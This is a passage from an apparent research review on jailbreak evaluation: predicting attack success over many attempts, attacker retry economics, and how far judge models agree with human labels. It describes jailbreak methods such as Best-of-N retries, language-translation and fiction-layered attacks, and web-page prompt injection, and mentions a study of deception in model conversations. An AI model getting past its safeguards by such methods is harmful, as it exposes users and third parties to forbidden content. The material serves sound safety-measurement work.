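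The same data show why the per-attempt rate is a poor way to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random text changes succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. By 15 attempts they had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are less precise than the predicted rates because the success rate rises very slowly near 95%, so a small error in the rate corresponds to many attempts.

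### Disputes about the hardest goals

SABER's predictions depend on the goals on which attacks are least likely to succeed, and a short test provides the least information about those goals. Two later papers dispute SABER's assumptions about these goals, in opposite directions.

Under a Beta distribution, every request has a success chance above zero, so the any-of-k rate approaches 100% as k grows. Zhang and colleagues doubted that this fitted their results against SAGE, where many requests failed in all 100 attempts. They changed the model so that some requests had a success chance of exactly zero and the rest followed a Beta distribution. It still fitted badly. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave an any-of-100 rate of 55.3%, when the measured rate was 67.0%. Even for 1,000 attempts it predicted only 64.5%, less than the rate measured at 100.

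Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of their data, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did. They drew no conclusions about anything beyond 100 attempts, which is sensible when a model cannot reproduce the data used to fit it. But the failure is weaker evidence against SABER itself, because they estimated the parameters with a different statistical technique. SABER's preferred version starts from the measured rate at 100 attempts, so it could not have missed that rate.

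100 failures also don't establish that a goal is impossible. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 26% of goals would have no successes in 100 attempts, even though every goal has some chance of success. A goal with no observed successes in 100 attempts could have a success chance of zero or of 1%, and at 1% an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that very hard requests are rarer than SABER assumes. In Biroli's model, a request's chance of success roughly follows a log-normal distribution, which has far fewer values extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded therefore falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, whereas in SABER's large-k formula it falls at a constant rate given by α. In Biroli's measurements, the equivalent of α rose from 0.1 at two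 attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Biroli fitted both prediction models to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, then used them to predict the results for 10,000 versions of each. The targets were two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Biroli's predictions of the share of requests for which every attempt would fail were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both targets. SABER's were off by factors of about 1.7 on the smaller target and 1.9 on the larger. Biroli's model was also more accurate than SABER's under a stricter judge.

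These errors barely affect the ASR, at least for the smaller model. The two methods were equally accurate for that model up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only once fewer than 0.1% of requests had yet to succeed, so the difference in ASR was less than 0.1 percentage points. The test also required far more data than SABER's, since Biroli collected 300 responses to each altered request. Most of the experiments altered the requests by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker can do only with access to the model's weights.

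Biroli raises a more general problem with extrapolation. A real test has a limited number of goals, and after enough attempts only the hardest one is left. The curve then depends on that goal's chance of success, and the expected share of goals not yet achieved shrinks exponentially. Another group had reported such a change from a power law to an exponential and treated it as a property of jailbreaking. Biroli found that in random subsets of the 400 requests, the change came later when the subset was larger, which suggests that dataset size causes it.

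Both criticisms may be right for the systems they concern. Biroli attacked models with no added defence, and almost every request eventually succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attacked models behind SAGE, and on two of the three main models most requests failed in all 100 attempts. SABER seems reasonable for predicting the result of ten times as many attempts on an undefended model, which is what Feng and colleagues tested. For a defended system, or for a much larger increase in attempts, there is not yet a good substitute for making the attempts.

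### When any-of-k is the right rate

CAISI recommends testing repeated attempts for applications where an attacker can retry without significant cost. The clearest case is an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, since retries take only computing time and nobody else sees the failures. An any-of-k rate with a very large k is appropriate there, and a low per-attempt success rate offers little protection.

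The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy when a prompt injection sends data to the attacker's server. In a jailbreak that asks for technical instructions, the attacker may have 100 responses, one of which is correct, and no way to tell which. In the experiment, the evaluator's judge identifies the correct response. If the attacker has no judge of similar quality, the any-of-k rate overstates what the attacker gets.

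Attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 attempts in their own tests were practically one attempt repeated, because their attack sent the same disguised prompt every time and they had set the target's temperature to zero with a fixed seed. The fault was easy to miss because each saved response looked normal. They reran everything at a temperature of 1 and now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count can signal this fault but doesn't prove it, because a classifier that blocks the attack also returns the same refusal every time.

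Failed attempts are riskier against a hosted service or a company's email agent. A provider may suspend an account after several suspicious requests, and an employee may report a strange email before the attacker can send another. A simple model shows how much this matters. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the attacker's campaign, then an attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

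$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

An attacker who has a 10% chance per attempt and keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually if nobody ever notices a failure. The chance of eventual success falls to 53% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, 18% if half do, and 10% if all do. In the last case, the per-attempt rate is the right measure, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

Most deployed systems fall in between, and few evaluators know the value of d. They can still publish the any-of-k rate for a range of k, so that readers can choose the number of attempts that seems realistic. The curve also shows how quickly attacks succeed, which the rate at a single large k does not. On Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, two of Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 95% and 89% of requests within 100 attempts. But among the requests where each attack succeeded, the first success typically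 took about 2 attempts for one and 13 for the other. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who expects to be caught after five attempts.

An injection planted on a public web page can also get many attempts, each on a different agent that visits the page. If 1,000 agents each read the page once and the attack works 1% of the time, the owner of any one agent faces a 1% risk, but the attacker can expect about ten victims and is almost certain to get at least one.

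## Judge models compared with human labels

An any-of-100 rate depends on 100 verdicts for each goal, and in jailbreak studies most of those verdicts come from a judge model. Audits comparing judge models' verdicts with human labels have found agreement ranging from about 50% to well over 90%, and one widely used judge has scored near both ends of that range.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

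Many early graders only checked whether the model had refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this made weak attacks look strong. One of their examples is a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly's team tried to reproduce the result, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help an attacker.

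Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores how useful a response would be to the attacker. A judge model reads the forbidden request and the response, then decides whether the response is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge marks "refused" as 1 or 0 and rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The software rescales those two ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of its two rescaled ratings. An answer rated 1 for both therefore also scores 0, and one rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

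To test this, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from 1 (least jailbroken) to 5 (fully jailbroken), and took the median rating. The responses came from 17 jailbreaks and four target models. One of the four was Dolphin, a model without safety training, which they added because the jailbreaks rarely worked on the others. These are some of the results, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

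| Grader | Average score minus human score | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| Grading prompt from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The search for refusal phrases overestimated success by almost half the scale. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks also had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to give higher ranks to attacks that people rated as less effective.

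The average errors depend heavily on which responses were in the sample. The published errors imply that labelers gave about three quarters of the responses the lowest possible rating. A grader that rarely gives a high score has a low average error on such a sample. OpenAI's moderation tool had a slightly smaller average error than PAIR's prompt, although its error was 0.76 on the responses that people considered at least partly harmful. StrongREJECT's error on those responses was 0.20, the lowest of any grader tested but more than twice its overall average.

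### One rubric, two very different recalls

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested StrongREJECT on a harder sample in *JailMeter*. They ran 11 jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini, discarded responses containing refusal phrases, and labeled 330 of the rest. They counted a response as a success if the model understood the request and gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer. Mu (2026) reports in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that 73 of the 330 met this standard.

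With GPT-4o mini as the judge, StrongREJECT had an accuracy of 80.89% and a recall of 25.71%, so it missed about three in four of the real successes. A grader that always answered "failure" would have had an accuracy of 77.88%, only about three percentage points lower. Llama Guard had that same 77.88% accuracy in the same test, with a recall of zero.

Huang and colleagues suggest that StrongREJECT's criteria are too abstract and push the judge towards cautious verdicts. Their own system, JailMeter, uses several calls to a language model to extract the parts of the response that bear on the original request, then judges only the extract. Its accuracy was 97.27% and its recall was 94.52%. But JailMeter had an advantage because the same team designed the system, chose the definition of success and labeled the data.

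Mu reran StrongREJECT on the same 330 responses with a different judge, an uncensored version of Qwen3.8 27B. StrongREJECT's accuracy was 93.0% and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.0%. Together these imply a recall of about 89%. With this judge, JailMeter ranked below StrongREJECT on its own data. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answers separately, was the best of the six systems.

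A rubric's recall therefore depends on the judge model that applies it. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, StrongREJECT's recall fell to zero when GPT-5.1 was the judge. They think a more capable model applies the strict criteria even more strictly. Another possible explanation is that some judges refuse to score harmful text. Mu chose an uncensored model to avoid this. Huang and colleagues' percentages for StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini fit a total of 314 responses, not 330, possibly because the judge returned no usable score for 16 of them. The two studies also differed in temperature, and perhaps in the score required for a success, so the judge model may not explain the whole gap.

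### A trained classifier and three prompted judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judge models on 596 HarmBench responses, each labeled by three people. One was HarmBench's own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to judge responses. The other three were small general-purpose models, which Gao gave a short prompt asking whether the response complied with the harmful request.

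The last column below is the ASR each judge would report. It is calculated from the judge's precision and recall and the number of responses that people labeled harmful, which works out to about 270.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
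| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision in the table, but using it as the judge would give an attack success rate less than a fifth of the true rate. A paper that gave only its judge's precision would not reveal this undercount. The classifier detects nearly all successful attacks, but it also marks about 16% of failed attacks as successes.

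Gao also found that adding harmless text around a response, without removing anything harmful, often changed the prompted judges' verdicts, rarely changed the classifier's, and occasionally misled a human annotator.

These results shouldn't count against prompted judges in general, because the three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune the prompt or test a frontier model. The classifier also had an advantage, because the HarmBench team built this dataset to validate it.

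Small judge models can undercount compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B to sort into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of them as compliance, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the responses because most were refusals, which both judges recognized. Gemini also undercounted compliance relative to human labels. People labeled a sample of the responses, and after reweighting to represent all 900, 28.2% complied, compared with 14.9% according to Gemini.

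### Accuracy near chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, using five methods that ranged from repeating the plain request to Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. People then labeled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Four judges rated the same responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

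Average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, but here it was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27B version of Gemma. Changing the score required for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

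Much of the difference from other audits comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They first ran a small trained version of StrongREJECT on all the responses, and people labeled only those it marked as harmful. For the main accuracy test, they kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of attack and model, which left 2,746 responses.

A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would mark every response in this sample as harmful and score exactly 50%, however good it was at recognising refusals. The sample contains none of the easy cases that raise accuracy elsewhere. If a judge labels 800 plain refusals with 99% accuracy and 200 hard cases with 55% accuracy, its overall accuracy is about 90%, but an audit of only the hard cases would give 55%. Both figures are correct, but they aren't comparable because they cover different sets of responses.

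The selection was reasonable, since labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget and revealed little. It also suits an attack like Best-of-N, which keeps trying until a judge flags a response, because the researcher then needs to know whether that response is really harmful. In the audit, a second judge was little help in deciding this. However, the audit can't show how many harmful responses judges miss overall, because the labelers never saw the ones that StrongREJECT missed.

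The audit also provides evidence against trusting a panel of judges. For some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Schwinn and colleagues then checked how often one judge was right when the other three had all contradicted the human label. The published figures for three of the judges are 17%, 23% and 30%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, these would have been close to their overall accuracies of 51% to 59%. Part of the overlap in mistakes may come from how the sample was selected, because every harmless response in it had already been labelled harmful by one judge, and similar judges might well make the same mistake. Still, agreement between two judges, such as the pair in COPEX, is weak evidence that either is right.

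Schwinn and colleagues describe 1,437 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from level 1 to level 5, so levels 3 to 5 could not contain more than 60% of them, which is below the 78% reported as harmful. If only 22% were harmful, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's "harmful" verdicts in this sample were wrong, but that figure is not safe to quote without recounting the labels.

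### Audits that found good agreement

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models stop refusing harmful requests when the grammar changes, for instance from a command to a conditional sentence. The judge was WildGuard, an open classifier. The researchers labeled 120 responses by hand, sampled across models and sentence forms, and WildGuard matched their labels on 110 (91.7%).

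They also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for what two labelers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83, so p_e must have been about 0.5, which suggests that refusals and compliant answers were about equally common. The high agreement therefore doesn't come from a sample made up mostly of refusals. With 120 responses, the 95% Wilson interval for the observed agreement is 85% to 95%, far above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

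The task was probably much easier than the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Klerings and colleagues' sample included answers to harmless requests, and no other judge had screened it first. Their attack changes only the grammar, so the answers are likely to be in ordinary prose, whereas attacks that append strings of characters can produce distorted text. The disagreements they describe were about whether the model had complied, which is simpler to judge than how harmful an answer is. In nine of the ten, WildGuard recorded a refusal where the person saw compliance, so the judge was more likely to understate the success rate than to inflate it.

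*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with financial wrongdoing, reports that Qwen3-32B was about 93.6% accurate as a judge, with a true positive rate of 91.5% and a false positive rate of 4.2%. Three people with graduate-level training in finance labeled each response in the sample. For each attack, the sample contained roughly 50 responses the judge had marked as successes and 50 it had marked as failures.

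This design measures precision well but can greatly overstate recall. The published rates imply that about 4% of the judge's "success" verdicts and 9% of its "failure" verdicts were wrong. Suppose the judge marks 100 of 1,000 responses as successes in a full test. About 96 of those would be correct, but about 80 of the 900 "failures" would also be successes. The judge's true positive rate would then be about 55%, not 91.5%. The benchmark's report acknowledges that the judge may slightly underestimate the success rate, but the underestimate might not be slight for an attack that rarely works.

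Other teams deliberately look for hard cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 responses that included extra cases where automated judges had disagreed. Two of the researchers labeled the responses, settled their differences, and classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the remaining 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). Adding disputed cases lowers agreement rates and excluding ambiguous ones raises them, so these figures don't show how well the judges would do on an ordinary sample or on the hardest cases.

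How often a judge agrees with people can also depend on the target model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, a GPT judge agreed with people much less often about responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 than about those from other models. A team that checks its judge on one model's responses therefore can't assume that the judge will agree with people as often about another's. In the same benchmark, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

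Comparing one judge's results across several audits makes it easier to see how much they depend on the sample and the definition. The HarmBench classifier is best suited to this because its weights are fixed and at least four of the audits used it.

| Audit | Responses | What people counted as success | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's own validation set | Harmful compliance | 90.1% |
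| Mu | 400 from a dataset that includes refusals | Partial or full success | 88.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 330 with refusals removed | A complete, on-topic answer | 80.3% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Answers to plain requests that another judge had flagged, half of them harmful | Partial or full compliance | 45% and 58%, for two target models |

The third row probably reflects how success was defined as much as how hard the responses were to judge. The classifier found 85% of the complete answers, but only 53% of its "success" verdicts matched the human labels. Many of the others may have been partial answers, which would count as successes in Mu's 400 responses but as failures in Huang and colleagues' 330. In those cases the classifier applied a looser standard than the labelers did, rather than misreading the response.

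The classifier's poor result in the fourth row is harder to attribute to the definition, because the labelers there accepted partial compliance. Selection is the more likely reason.

### What the human labels settle

All of these audits treat the human label as correct, but what the label means depends on the labelers' instructions. The table shows how five hypothetical responses to a request for forbidden technical instructions would be labeled under three definitions.

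| Response | Did the model comply? | Is the answer complete and on topic? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | No | No | No |
| Cheerful agreement followed by generalities | Yes | No | No |
| The first half of a correct method | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| A full, confident method with a fatal error | Yes | Yes | No |
| A full, correct method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ASR is 80% under the first definition, 40% under the second and 20% under the third. A judge that applied one definition perfectly would look inaccurate when compared with labels based on another.

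Schwinn and colleagues explicitly chose the first kind of label. Their labelers assessed intent and compliance, and could mark a response as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. Klerings and colleagues also recorded compliance. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer with specific, actionable steps, but did not require testing whether the steps were correct. StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring usefulness, but a "convincing" answer can be false, so a confidently described method with a fatal error might score very well.

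Labels that record whether a model complied, regardless of the quality of its answer, are enough for some purposes, such as checking whether safety training made the model refuse. People without specialist knowledge can also apply these labels fairly reliably. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of the assignments that outside labelers had completed and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

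Labels that record only whether a model was willing to answer are a poor way to compare attacks, because they don't measure answer quality, and the attacks that produce the most compliance may also make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers without a jailbreak, so any drop in its StrongREJECT score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to reduce the quality of Dolphin's answers. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the jailbreaks to 171 ordinary multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o.

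Labelers can agree on a label that is wrong. Three annotators who labeled 100 of the JailMeter responses had a kappa of 0.86, which Huang and colleagues take as confirmation that their criterion is objective and the labels are reliable. The kappa is good evidence that the annotators understood the rule in the same way, but they could still all judge a set of instructions complete without knowing that it would fail.

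People also agree least on the responses where a judge most needs checking. When Bin Safi's reference judge called a response evasive, the human labels matched its verdict only 48.7% of the time for one target model and 42.5% for the other. Some of the mismatch arose because the human labels had two extra categories. But a response that gives some relevant information within fiction or alongside disclaimers is hard to classify under any scheme, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* set aside 45% of its audit sample as ambiguous or partial.

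Checking whether an answer would work takes much more effort. The LessWrong post *can 7b 8b llms judge their own homework* labeled 600 responses from a small model for competence and, separately, for completeness. A response counted as competent if its code did what the user asked for or its recipe would make the stated product. A labeler can easily run a program but would not follow a recipe for explosives to test it, so labels for that kind of answer depend on the labeler's own expertise.

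Souly and colleagues reduced this difficulty by choosing requests whose answers are easy to verify. They wanted a person with internet access to be able to write a good answer within an hour, which also meant that publishing the responses would do little harm. However, a successful attack on these requests gives the attacker little that they couldn't find by searching for an hour. Checking answers to the requests that would matter most takes scarce expertise, and publishing those answers for others to check could be dangerous.

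## Changing the judge, its wording or its run while the response stays the same

Human labels are expensive, but an evaluator can find some of a judge model's faults without them. The evaluator grades a saved set of responses twice, changing one thing about the grading the second time. Any difference in the verdicts must come from the grading, because the responses are the same.

If two yes-or-no verdicts on the same response use the same definition of success but disagree, exactly one is wrong, though comparing them doesn't show which. If they agree, both could still be wrong.

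### Running the same judge again

The simplest test is to repeat the grading with nothing changed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, asked which answer in each pair was safer, and then asked again. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on public benchmarks that rank models by the quality of their answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

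| Study | Verdicts that changed at temperature 0 | Verdicts that changed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 0% to 5.7%, depending on the judge | not tested |
| Ayyagari | 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark | not tested |
| Yagubyan | 2.8% and 7.9% | 13.3% and 13.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant counted changes from one run to the next, while Yagubyan counted verdicts that differed from the majority. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Other measurements fall in a similar range. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives 2% to 9% for frontier judges, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as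 70% at temperature 1.

Rounding differences on busy servers probably cause most of the changes at temperature zero, as they do for other model outputs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that differences this small can change a verdict only if the judge's scores for the two options were almost tied. This fits Ayyagari's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, where the verdict changed on only about one item in eight. The rate of change was around 40% on those items and 4.9% overall.

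As with repeated trials of an attack, averages are much steadier than individual verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, but win rates moved by only 0.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. But with either of the two Claude Sonnet judges, two identical runs produced a different top three or top five about half the time.

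### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting distorts an ASR when it combines repeated trials of an attack. It makes more sense for repeated verdicts on one saved response, because the response either meets the definition of success or doesn't.

Suppose two saved responses are both real failures. On any run, the judge has a 20% chance of calling the first a success and a 70% chance of calling the second one. The table gives the chance that the majority verdict is wrong.

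| Chance of a wrong verdict on each run | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% |

Voting across a judge's runs almost eliminates occasional mistakes. But when all the runs share a bias, perhaps because the judge misreads a certain kind of answer, voting makes the resulting mistake nearly certain.

Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority from all 50 runs 95% of the time on average. For the less stable half of the questions, even 15 runs matched only 90% of the time. These figures measure how many runs the judge's verdict takes to stabilize. Yagubyan also calls the minority verdicts incorrect, which would follow only if the judge's usual verdict were always right.

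Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, compared a judge's repeated verdicts with expert labels, though for students' science answers rather than attacks. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked each answer as correct or incorrect ten times. When they accepted any grade with more than half of the votes, 77.4% of the accepted grades matched the experts. When they accepted only unanimous grades, 81.1% matched, but this rule left about 14% of the answers ungraded. Nearly one unanimous grade in five was still wrong. *The Great Pretender* treats a response as genuinely harmful if every repeated verdict is "harmful", but this result suggests that unanimity is not enough to establish harm.

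### Using a different judge

Changing the judge can reverse a safety ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making Haiku look safer. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, making Sonnet look safer. Almost all of the change is in Haiku's ASR, but the percentages don't show which judge scored its responses correctly.

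Searching for refusal phrases can give a much lower or a much higher rate than another judge. In a second case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, this kind of string matching gave an ASR of 0 on every model for a jailbreak based on persuasion, while a different judge gave rates of up to 43%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports the opposite pattern for attacks that translate the request into a less common language. These attacks scored 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B applying the StrongREJECT rubric. They ranked first of eight attacks under keyword matching and last under Qwen3.

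In that second case, the researchers read some of the responses. For one of the three target models, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. They contained neither a refusal nor an answer, so the keyword rule was clearly wrong to count them as successes. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attacks a success rate of 62.7%. For DeepInception, the attack built on layers of fiction, it counted no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 counted 56. Neither the classifier nor Qwen3 was consistently stricter. The classifier was given only one response per goal, chosen by a separate model, and that selection could explain part of its disagreement with the other judges on the translation attacks.

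Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, ran a cleaner test, although it concerned deception in ordinary conversations. They collected 120 conversations from each of three models and had those models judge all of them with the same written rubric. The table gives the percentage of conversations each judge considered free of deception.

| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
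|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last depending on the judge. Two of the three judges rated their own model highest, which may reflect self-preference, but Grok rated Opus above itself. Grok's scores for the three models are also so close that their order depends on a handful of conversations.

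The first row also shows that similar totals can hide disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Opus gave 82% and 80%, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged as deceptive, both flagged only 10. If each conversation has one right label under the rubric, one judge was wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them mislabeled 13 or more of the 120 conversations, or about 11%.

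Changing the judge usually affects results more than rerunning the same one. When Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the first set of conversations five times, the result stayed between 81% and 83%, while results across the three judges ranged from 80% to 95%. Ayyagari chose 15 pairs of models in which there was some reason to expect one to beat the other, such as being a newer version. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the expected winner came out ahead in every run for 12 of the pairs, but it came out ahead under every judge for only 8.

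Some evaluators respond by requiring several judges to agree. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with its rate when three judges all had to label a response successful. The rates fell most for attacks whose own judges were permissive. But adding judges under this rule can't raise a success rate, so the drop doesn't prove that the lost successes were false.

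### Rewording the instructions

Rewriting a judge model's prompt can noticeably change how it grades the same responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them at temperature zero with 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. They differed in phrasing, in whether they cast the judge as an expert, and in whether they had it assess the response claim by claim or as a whole.

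For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of introduction, phrasing alone accounted for up to 20.1 points. One of these prompts called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and gave 15.3%, while another called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" and gave 33.3%. The two prompts also differed in other words, so this comparison doesn't show that the job title caused the gap.

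Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total and whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, but some of these ranges were large relative to the category's average rate. For requests about illegal activities, the average rate was 3.4% and the range was 3.1 points.

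DeepSeek V3 looked the least safe of the six models under all 12 judge prompts, but the ranking of models with similar harmful rates depended on the prompt. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels for these responses and says the results can't identify the most accurate prompt.

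Yagubyan tried two versions of a prompt that were meant to be equivalent, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A few of those might have changed even with the same wording, because each majority came from only 20 runs and the verdicts on some questions were split almost evenly.

### Changing the standard for success

The wording in Zhang's test was supposed to leave the standard alone. An evaluator can also change the standard itself, sometimes without noticing. Suppose someone asks a model how to get into another person's email account, and it replies:

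*I can't help with breaking into an account. In general, accounts are compromised through reused passwords and fake login pages, so it is worth turning on two-step verification.*

The reply names two ways in which accounts are compromised, but nobody could use it to break into one. The attack therefore succeeded under a rule that counts any relevant information and failed under one that requires a complete and usable answer, and both verdicts are correct under their rules. The GPT score in *Imprompter* was based on the first kind of rule, and the labels for JailMeter were based on the second.

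Fogliato and colleagues kept the conversations, the judge and the definitions of deception the same, and changed only how much evidence the judge needed before flagging a conversation. About 80% of conversations passed when any plausible evidence was enough to flag them, and more than 90% passed when the evidence had to be direct and unambiguous. The share flagged as deceptive therefore fell by about half.

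If the judge gives a score, the pass mark has a similar effect. For example, if StrongREJECT's judge rates a response 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, each rating rescales to 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The response passes if 0.5 is enough, but fails under the rule in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which requires a score above 0.5. If the evaluator mistakenly divided the ratings by 5 instead of rescaling them, the score would be 0.6 and the response would pass under either rule. The thesis behind *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* prints the formula without the rescaling step, so a reader can't be sure whether the software applied it.

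The number of possible labels also affects a judge's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues replaced the two labels for student answers with five, the judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Some fall is inevitable because there are more ways to be wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge often confused "correct" with "partially correct". A judge using a five-level scale for attacks would probably have the same difficulty with the middle levels, which cover partial compliance.

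### Tone and closing remarks

The tests so far left the response unchanged. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant changed its style but kept its content. They first paired each answer with a copy that differed only in some superficial feature, such as an apologetic tone, and asked the judge which was safer. The two are equally safe, so the judge should declare a tie. Because the right verdict is known in advance, this is one of the few tests that can show, without human labels, that a judge is wrong and not merely inconsistent.

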